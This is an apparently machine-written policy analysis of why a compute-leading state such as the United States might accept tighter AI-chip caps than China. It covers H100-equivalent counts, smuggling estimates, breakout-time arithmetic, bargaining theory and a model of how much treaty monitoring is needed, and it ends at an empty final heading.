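# Why a compute-leading state might accept tighter caps than its rivals

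## What would a tighter cap on the leader in AI chips mean?

An international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would probably limit AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models, or how their owners may use them. The United States has several times as many of these chips as China, its strongest rival, so any common limit low enough to matter would take more from the United States than from anyone else. A "tighter cap" on the leader can mean a limit that requires it to cut more than its rival, or one that leaves it with fewer chips than its rival. Most public proposals involve only a deeper cut, and no agreement of either sort exists.

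### Why the number of chips limits AI development

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Each round of adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which ordinary processors do too slowly. AI chips do many thousands of these operations at once, so a company with enough chips can train a leading model in weeks or months. People in the field call this computing capacity "compute".

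The speed of research also depends on compute. Developers use it to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research themselves. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because research does not divide neatly among parallel workers. The compute left after training and research goes to running finished models for customers or an army.

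Money cannot quickly make up for a shortage of chips. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and demand still exceeds supply. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, judged in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of compute, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

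### Counting in H100-equivalents

Counting chips is misleading because they differ so much in speed. Analysts instead convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Owners*, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

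Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, count each of Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and each Ascend 910C, made by the Chinese company Huawei, as 0.76. They used these values to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. They worked out how much power the buildings could use from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and inferred the mix of chips from Huawei's sales. From this they estimated that the site holds about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of an older model, which comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest in China. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 14 times as many.

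The unit is crude because it records only rated peak speed in one type of arithmetic. It ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is running. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a digest of its hardware research, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that this may not match real performance.

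A cap could also limit electric power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts China's share of world compute at around 5% in H100-equivalents and 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips draw more power for the same work. An equal cap in gigawatts would therefore leave China with less computing capacity than the United States, so the two countries would have to negotiate the unit as well as the level of the cap.

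### Current stocks and shares

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put the American share of newly acquired compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share by number of chips was about 18%, well above its share of compute, because it relies on slower chips.

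These shares imply a ratio of about seven to one, the same figure Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack puts it at nine to one. The estimates differ partly because the analysts count different things.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to attribute about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 to the main American cloud companies. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, including an estimate for smuggled chips. These totals will soon be out of date, because global AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Little of the new supply is Chinese. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

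### Chips owned, located and rented

A treaty would have to specify whether it limits chips by owner, location or user. The figure of 16 million describes ownership. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States, since these companies commonly build abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. They rent most of it from the cloud companies, and the ownership figures count it as belonging to those companies.

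Chinese companies rent compute too. The amount is not publicly known, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end would add a third to what Chinese companies use. At the high end, they would have several times more compute than any count of Chinese-owned chips suggests. However, rented chips would help China less in a crisis than owned ones, because an American owner could cut off access the day an agreement broke down.

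Washington has begun to close this channel. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

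The location of chips can be just as hard to determine. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had not approved imports on that scale. An H200 matches an H100 in rated arithmetic speed, so this stockpile equals nearly a third of China's estimated total at the end of 2025. Whether it counts toward China's total depends on how that total is defined.

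### What smuggling does to the count

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two approaches. One starts from indictments and press investigations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and the other multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by the volume each might handle. Public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling comes to light; Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute at the median estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

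Trade statistics are also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a newer, higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, where they say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure refers to data-centre power, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100 including cooling and other overheads, it corresponds to about a million H100-equivalents, and to more if many of the chips are recent models. A baseline for China that could be off by a million chips is a serious problem for any cap set near that level.

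### Four kinds of limit

The simplest rule is to cut every party's chips by the same percentage. If each gives up half, the leader loses far more chips than its rivals, but the ratio between their stocks stays the same.

An equal ceiling allows every state the same absolute number of AI chips, but it already requires very unequal cuts. Only states above the ceiling have to reduce their stocks, and the state with the most chips has to cut the most. A follower below the ceiling gives up only future growth.

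A lower cap for the leader than for the follower would reverse their ranking. Few proposals include one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, discusses agreements built around a single limit on the size of a training run. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let large data centres keep their chips, under private ownership, if monitors could confirm that the centres did only non-AI work or permitted AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers an earlier step, locating existing chips and gathering them in fewer places. Where such rules weigh more on the United States, it is because the country has more computing power for them to cover.

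The remaining option is to let the leader keep its chips but put stricter limits on how it uses them, for example on the share of compute that may go to research. Parrack discusses a version that the United States could adopt by itself, capping the compute that companies use for research and development while they go on deploying AI as before. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China puts half of its unit into research. The United States could match that with under 6% of its compute. It would then have 8.5 units left for other work, about 17 times China's remaining half unit. The leader would keep every chip and an overwhelming advantage in deployment, even though a research share of 6% against 50% looks like a harsh concession.

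### Breakout time

What a limit on chips buys is mostly time. Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is how long a state that breaks the agreement would need to reach a forbidden capability. For a ban on training runs above a certain size, a first approximation is a single division:

breakout time = forbidden training compute ÷ usable computing speed

Suppose the leader has 16 million H100-equivalents and the follower has 2 million, close to the estimates above for the end of 2025. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% of this speed is usable, or 4×10^14 operations per second. If the forbidden run takes 10^28 operations, the leader's chips would finish it in about 18 days at their combined 6.4×10^21 operations per second. The follower's chips would need about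 145 days at 8×10^20.

An equal ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents would give both sides about 289 days. To reach it, the leader would have to scrap or surrender 94% of its chips and the follower 50%. The entire United States would then have slightly less compute than its largest single site, Colossus 2, holds today.

The table applies the same arithmetic to an example of each limit.

| Limit | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Leader's breakout time | Follower's breakout time |
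|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 million | 2 million | 18 days | 145 days |
| 50% cut for all | 8 million | 1 million | 36 days | 289 days |
| Equal ceiling of 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 289 days | 289 days |
| Lower ceiling for the leader | 0.5 million | 1 million | 579 days | 289 days |
| Limits on use only | 16 million | 2 million | 18 days | 145 days |

The leader gives up the least under limits on use (bottom row), but these limits do not change breakout time, because a state that decides to cheat still has all its chips. If both sides also keep buying chips, breakout time shrinks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which neither side advances its AI but both keep installing hardware. The visible capability gap stays the same, while the time available to respond to a secret breakout falls. In the example here, if chip stocks tripled, the follower's breakout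 time would fall from 145 days to 48 and the leader's from 18 to 6.

Hidden chips shorten the time as well. A follower that declared 1 million H100-equivalents and hid another 660,000, the median estimate for smuggling, would need 174 days instead of 289. If it hid 1.6 million, it would need 111 days.

The division also assumes that a government can use all of the country's chips for one training run. That is doubtful for the United States, whose chips belong to competing companies and are spread across many sites. One company with a fifth of the leader's chips would need about 90 days. Parrack takes seriously the possibility that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. New construction, however, could shorten a long run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites about four months as the fastest completion so far of a frontier data centre, so a state facing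 a 289-day run could add capacity before the run finished, provided it could get the chips.

Three larger omissions are not about hardware: algorithms, existing models and talent. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given capability, so a method three times as efficient would cut 289 days to 96. A state that already has a strong model need not start from nothing. Talent determines how well a state uses its chips. The United States is probably ahead on all three. Wang puts the lead of its best models at six to nine months and notes that American companies can pay for many of the world's best engineers, a good number of them from China. Equal chips would therefore not make the two sides equal, at least at first. But methods leak and people move, so a lead in methods or talent is easier to copy than a lead in chips.

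So the equal ceiling in the example looks like a poor deal for the leader, which gives up most of the hardware and gets the smaller improvement in warning. The leader gives up 15 million H100-equivalents and the follower 1 million. In return, the follower's breakout time grows by about 145 days, while the leader's grows by 271.

Two American publications that favour some restraint on AI do not require the United States to give up its advantage in chips. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that a pause or slowdown needs reciprocal Chinese restraint. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the two governments to discuss the subject in their September talks. Anthropic, one of the companies whose compute a cap would restrict, has argued that the present task for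 America and its allies is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". These positions leave open why the leading side would agree to a limit that sets it back more than its rival.

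## What bargaining position does a lead in chips give?

In standard bargaining theory, the side that needs a deal less gets better terms. The United States has about eight times China's chips on the figures used above, so it should be able to insist on a looser cap than China's. But chip counts are only a rough guide to how well each country would do if talks failed.

### How the alternative to a deal sets its terms

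Economists call what each party expects if talks fail its disagreement outcome. Here that is continued racing, with whatever wealth, security and danger it would bring. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash published *The Bargaining Problem*, which gave a rule for where two rational parties should settle. He put a number, called utility, on how much each party values an outcome. The rule, now known as the Nash bargaining solution, selects the agreement with the largest value of

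(leader's utility − leader's disagreement utility) × (follower's utility − follower's disagreement utility)

Nash showed that his bargaining solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. The parties leave no possible gain unused, parties in identical positions get identical terms, the units of utility don't affect the outcome, and neither does removing options that nobody would have chosen. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing the first condition with a requirement that each party gain from the deal yields the same rule.

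Suppose avoiding a race is worth 100 points, which the two states divide through the terms of their caps. Without a deal, the leader would get 40 points and the follower 20, and the costs and dangers of racing would destroy the other 40. If the leader gets x points from a deal, the follower gets 100 − x, and the product of the two states' gains over racing is (x − 40)(80 − x). This is largest when the leader gets 60 points and the follower 40, so each gains 20 over racing. If points track permitted chips, a joint total of 2 million H100-equivalents would split into 1.2 million for the leader and 0.8 million for the follower.

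Where points can pass freely between the parties, as here, the solution reduces to a short formula:

leader's share = (total + leader's disagreement outcome − follower's disagreement outcome) ÷ 2

The leader gains half a point in the deal for every point by which its own prospects without a deal improve or the follower's worsen.

Chips affect the bargain only through what each government expects to get from a race. If both governments thought a race would probably end in catastrophe, the leader might expect 12 points from it and the follower 8. The leader's share would then be 52, barely more than half, despite its huge advantage in hardware. A leader that feared the race more than its rival did would get less than half. If it expected 8 points and the follower expected 20, the formula would give the leader 44, which amounts to a tighter cap.

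### The follower's veto

Washington might propose to cap both countries at their present ratio. Before agreeing, Beijing would compare the offer with where it expects to be in several years. If it expected its own chip industry to close the gap, its outcome without a deal might be worth 45 points instead of 20. Washington's share would then drop to 47.5, although it would still have far more chips on the day of signing.

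A veto is credible only if the follower is willing to accept the harm that using it would cause. China has already blocked imports of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell there, even though Chinese companies badly needed it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considers this almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The tactic may have worked. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, partly because officials worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, instead treats China's refusal of American chips as a real attempt to become self-reliant. On either reading, Beijing is willing to go without compute for a while to improve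 its position later.

### Equal numbers as a natural point of agreement

In the first example, both sides do better than they would by racing under any division that gives the leader between 40 and 80 points. Nash's solution is one such division. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers who face such a range tend to settle on a conspicuous outcome, because each expects the other to expect it. Equal numbers are about as conspicuous as an outcome can be. Experiments lend this some support. They have found no consistent backing for any of the formal bargaining models, and some participants went for an easy solution that left both sides better off.

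An equal ceiling would give each side 50 points. That is 10 more than the leader would get by racing, and 30 more than the follower would. The leader might still accept an even split because it would be hard to explain why it should get 55 rather than 53 or 58.

Equality can mean equal chips, equal gigawatts or equal percentage cuts, though. These make very different treaties, and each government will find the one that suits it the most natural. A state would also reject a deal that is worse for it than no deal, however conspicuous the proposed number is. For example, a leader that expected 55 points from racing would reject an equal ceiling that gave it less.

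### Trading a lead that will shrink

A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to settle early. In the example, it can get 60 points now but only 50 once both sides expect to do equally well in a race. Keeping the 60 is difficult because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its greater strength to demand new terms later, a problem James Fearon described in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) develops the point, arguing that if power shifts far and fast enough, the declining side may prefer to fight at once, even though both sides know that fighting is wasteful.

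The same logic can apply to a race. Suppose there are two periods, each worth 100 points. By racing now, the leader could seize an advantage worth 70 points in each period, minus a one-time loss of 15, for a total of 125. If it holds back, the follower catches up, and the leader can secure only 15 points in the second period. Even if the follower conceded everything in the first period, the leader would total only 115, so it races. If the follower rose more slowly and left the leader with 35 points in the second period, the follower's best offer would be worth 135 to the leader. That is more than the leader would get by racing, so the two could strike a deal.

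A cap on chips has one advantage over the bargains Fearon and Powell had in mind, because it limits what shifts the balance of power. While the cap holds, the follower cannot use a larger chip stock to reopen the terms. But the follower could keep building chip factories and leave the treaty when they were ready, so a leader worried about being overtaken would want the agreement to cover chip production too.

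### The cap as part of a larger exchange

Governments seldom negotiate over one issue at a time. Suppose the leader accepts 45 points on chips, leaving 55 for the follower. In return, the follower makes a concession on another issue, perhaps inspection rights or trade, that gives the leader 20 points and takes 10 from the follower. The leader ends with 65 and the follower with 45. Both do better than in the original bargain, which gave them 60 and 40, even though the chip clause alone looks like a defeat for the leader.

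Chips already feature in bargaining of this kind. One of the two paths Rhodium Group examines is a "transactional" approach by President Trump, under which Chinese firms would rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. But if chips are linked to other issues, a dispute over tariffs could end a chip agreement that was working well.

### Do relative gains matter?

So far each state has cared only about its own points. Joseph Grieco objected to this assumption in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988), on the ground that today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's utility as

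U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Under the equal ceiling the leader gains 10 points over racing and the follower 30. With k at 0.5, the leader's utility is 10 − 0.5 × 20, or zero. A leader any more sensitive than that would refuse a treaty that makes it better off. The Nash division, where each side gains 20, passes whatever the value of k.

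Duncan Snidal replied in "Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation" (1991) that the worry is strong only when there are two states. With many, a state that cooperates with one partner also gains on all the others, so it matters less if that partner gains slightly more. His argument does little to ease the worry about AI chips, because the United States and China together hold more than four-fifths of the world's compute.

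In "Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory" (1991), Powell argued instead that states do not value being ahead for its own sake. They worry about a partner's gains when the partner could use those gains against them, and they worry less when force is too costly to use. On this view, k depends on circumstances. It would be high if a modest advantage in compute could quickly become a decisive military one, and low if the leader could see an attempt coming and stop it. Powell's account seems the most useful of the three here because it identifies something a treaty could change.

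### Is the American lead growing?

The bargaining position a lead in chips gives depends on where the United States and China expect to be in a few years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number, and that its new Ascend 950 is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI's full report puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million.

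Huawei makes about 80% of China's home-produced AI compute, so all Chinese chipmakers together might add 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. If it took the same share of Nvidia's output, it would add about 18 million. By this rough calculation, the ratio of US to Chinese compute stocks would rise from eight to one to about eleven to one, before counting China's imports and smuggled chips.

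Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about the processors themselves, calculating that SMIC, which manufactures them, could make tens of millions a year if it made nothing else. The two findings are compatible because processors without fast memory are of limited use, but they mean that China's output could jump if its memory makers succeeded.

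Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In December 2025 McGuire used 800,000 chips as a very aggressive assumption for that year's production, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because even under those generous assumptions Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. In a Hudson Institute paper, Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 output at only 1% to 2% of America's.

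The American lead in chips is much less certain after 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuitry in its AI chips from 2030 to make up for its less advanced manufacturing. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own machines for printing the densest chips before 2030. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a very serious chance that China overtakes the United States after 2030 if it masters those machines while American data centres run short of power.

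American policy will also affect the ratio. Rhodium Group compared the transactional approach with strict enforcement, which would end smuggling, remote access and H200 sales. The table shows the ratio, under each policy, of US compute to the compute Chinese firms could use, including what they rent.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
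|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The American lead keeps growing to 2030 in only one of the four cases. In the other three it is smaller in 2030 than in 2027, which suggests that the United States' bargaining position may be strongest within the next year or so.

While its lead is growing, the leader can get a better deal by waiting. If a year's delay raised what the leader would get without a deal from 40 to 48 points and cut what the follower would get from 20 to 12, the leader's share of a deal would rise from 60 to 68 points. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two parties take turns making offers, patience also increases a party's share. If each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 5% for the leader and 10% for the follower, a leader that makes the first offer gets 69% of the value.

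If the extra year of racing carries more than about a 12% chance of a disaster that leaves nothing to divide, waiting for 68 points is worth less than taking 60 today. A growing lead also reverses the commitment problem. The United States is then the rising side, and China has to wonder whether Washington will demand new terms in two years. A leader in that position may have to give up chips to make its promise to keep the deal believable.

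### Total compute or concentrated compute?

A ratio of eight or twelve to one may overstate the leader's advantage. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the analyst Barath Harithas, argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China only needs enough chips in one place for one company to match the best American models, much as a nuclear power can deter a rival that has more warheads. Harithas judged that China could already match training runs on 100,000 chips, then the largest in America, and might keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

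The evidence since then is mixed. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has passed 100,000 chips, but they are so slow that it remains far behind the largest American site. Yet Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, puts the lead of American models at six to nine months, which is small for a country with so much more compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes the closeness of Chinese models to skilled researchers, gaps in the export controls and large-scale distillation, which means copying a stronger model by training on its outputs.

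RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that total compute matters. Similarly, a country with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot make as many or experiment as widely. Parrack goes further and considers the multiyear lead in compute a more important American advantage than a few months' lead in research, because it would let the United States put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces.

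The American lead in chips gives Washington limited bargaining power if one excellent model is enough to threaten the leader, because China would then do well even without a deal. The lead gives Washington much more power if the contest depends on how many AI systems are at work. Harithas himself expected China's pooling strategy to fail in the long run, when a single leading model would need millions of chips. This is another reason for Beijing to prefer an early agreement and for Washington to prefer a later one.

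### The case for widening the lead

Many people in American policy would not trade the lead at all. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if they tightened controls on chips and stopped distillation. It wants that lead partly because it expects AI to remove the need for human enforcers, which has limited authoritarian governments, and it does not want the Chinese Communist Party to get such AI first. It also thinks a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and make governments reluctant to regulate.

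*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that advantages in compute build on each other. Better algorithms come from experiments, experiments need chips, and AI systems now do a growing part of the research, so a lead in chips would become a lead in methods. If that is true, a leader that accepted a tighter cap would lose more than the chips it gave up. The paper also argues that democracies have only a short time in which they can pull ahead by building AI infrastructure.

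Anthropic supports dialogue with China on safety and believes the prospects are best when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. This fits Nash's formula only up to a point, because a bigger lead improves the terms the leader can demand but also shrinks what it stands to gain from any agreement. A leader that expected 75 points from racing, against 20 for the follower, would have only 5 points left to bargain over on its own side. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

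Since the summer of 2026, export controls have also been defended as a way to let the United States slow its own AI development. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies argue that AI that builds its own successors may be dangerous enough to need speed limits, but that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows too. Export controls would slow China without its consent. The United States could then restrain itself while keeping a wide lead, without offering China anything.

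### Export controls as leverage

Some supporters of a mutual pause instead value the controls because they make racing less attractive to China. If lifting them would raise China's disagreement outcome from 20 points to 30, then lifting them before talks would cut the leader's share from 60 to 55 and gain it nothing in return. On this view, the leader should offer to relax controls as part of an agreement, just as states disarm under a treaty rather than in preparation for one.

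Critics of this reasoning point out that the United States introduced the controls in 2022 to stay ahead, with no plan to exchange them for a pause. They think the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, but that the two countries lack trust, which each new restriction reduces. Supporters answer that the diplomatic damage is done and that easing the controls now would not repair it. Neither side has much evidence about how China would respond. It seems clear, though, that the controls have little bargaining value unless China believes the United States would give them up for the right offer.

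There is also disagreement about whether the controls weaken China for long. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and others in the industry have argued that they speed up China's drive for self-reliance, and that selling chips would keep it dependent. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its large chip programmes years before the controls existed. Epoch AI finds that the restrictions limit both the quality and the quantity of Huawei's chips. The evidence supports the controls for the next few years, but it is weaker for the 2030s, when China's drive for self-reliance might succeed.

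Whether a concession can be withdrawn matters as much as its size. McGuire calculates that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Washington could not take those chips back if talks failed. Rented compute is easier to withdraw because, under the November 2026 rule on remote access, the United States could grant licences in stages as China carried out its side of a bargain, and revoke them if China stopped.

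## What is a verified limit on the rival worth to the leader?

The United States would be bargaining for a limit on China that it can verify. How much that limit is worth depends on how well the United States could do without it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models both a leader that stops AI development on its own and one that stops under an agreement. Many of the model's inputs are illustrative, so the results are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting when a treaty would fail.

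### Stopping alone

The follower in the model advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods by publication, copying or theft. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap in capability each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

months. Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion at the moment of the halt divided by the speed of the follower's own research.

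Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that speed it would cover 100 points in six months, so it is six months behind. But once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, and diffusion slows. After six months it still has 31 points to go, which takes another six months.

Gan chose numbers that match the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a halted leader. These figures imply that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress if the lag is six months, and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured this share directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI, is less optimistic and thinks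 a lone American pause might gain around six months.

The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and puts the freed compute into safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%.

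So Chinese participation makes a one-year pause hardly any safer, but it lets the leader keep its lead through the year and gives it the option of pausing for longer. Alone, the leader cannot pause for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake it. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

These low figures depend on the assumption that whichever country finishes first makes the other's AI harmless, for example by some defensive intervention. If the follower's development stays dangerous until the follower also finishes, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. A limit that lapses with the pause is then worth much less to the leader, which would also need the follower to adopt better safety practices.

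The leader has other ways to gain time that don't require China's consent. In the model, halving diffusion through better security lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as export controls might, adds 1.5 months. The leader could also slow down without stopping, and it would keep its lead as long as it moved at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the model, that takes less than 1% of the leader's compute. But at that pace the leader has almost no margin, and the follower's dangerous systems arrive at about the same time as the leader's.

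### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Under an agreement, each government can keep its promise to pause or secretly advance. Gan gives the outcomes these values:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These numbers are based on a value of 1 for survival, 4 for control over what AI makes possible, and a catastrophe risk of 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both countries pause, each has a 90% chance of surviving with half the control, so each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

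Without monitoring, each side does better by advancing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0. Inspectors can change this if they find cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose they make m findings a month on average and the cheat needs w months to succeed. They then catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that they catch ends up in an open race worth 1.0, and one that they miss gets 3.2. Cheating stops paying when

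m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

With a response window of 12 months, this works out at 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. Inspectors would catch only 32% of secret advances in time. That is just enough to deter a government that maximises its expected payoff, because a secret advance would then be worth 2.5 on average (a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2), the same as complying.

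This might not reassure a leader much, because a follower that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

Neither country would fund that much monitoring. Each values mutual restraint 1.5 points more than racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27 points for every finding per month. The most either would fund is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that level, monitoring can deter cheating only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

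### Why the agreement has a clock

The follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months but shrinks as both countries install more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. Once it drops below 6.9 months, at month 18.9, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth, and cooperation can no longer be sustained.

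This date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If the two sides also agree to do the same safety research, and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

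If the agreement froze the follower's chip stock, a secret advance would take as long late in the pause as at the beginning, and the window would stop shrinking. A verified chip cap is therefore worth more to the leader than a verified promise to stop training, provided the follower's algorithms don't improve in the meantime.

The leader must also be willing to race again when it catches the follower cheating. In the example it is willing, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But if governments believed that a race carried the 80% risk in Gan's larger scenario, the leader would rather stay paused. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. Safety research eventually makes the threat to race credible, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the scenario's risk is much lower, the threat is credible from the start,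 but the agreement is worth too little to justify the monitoring. For example, cooperation lasts three days if full-speed development carries a 25% risk.

### What China's actual chip stock implies

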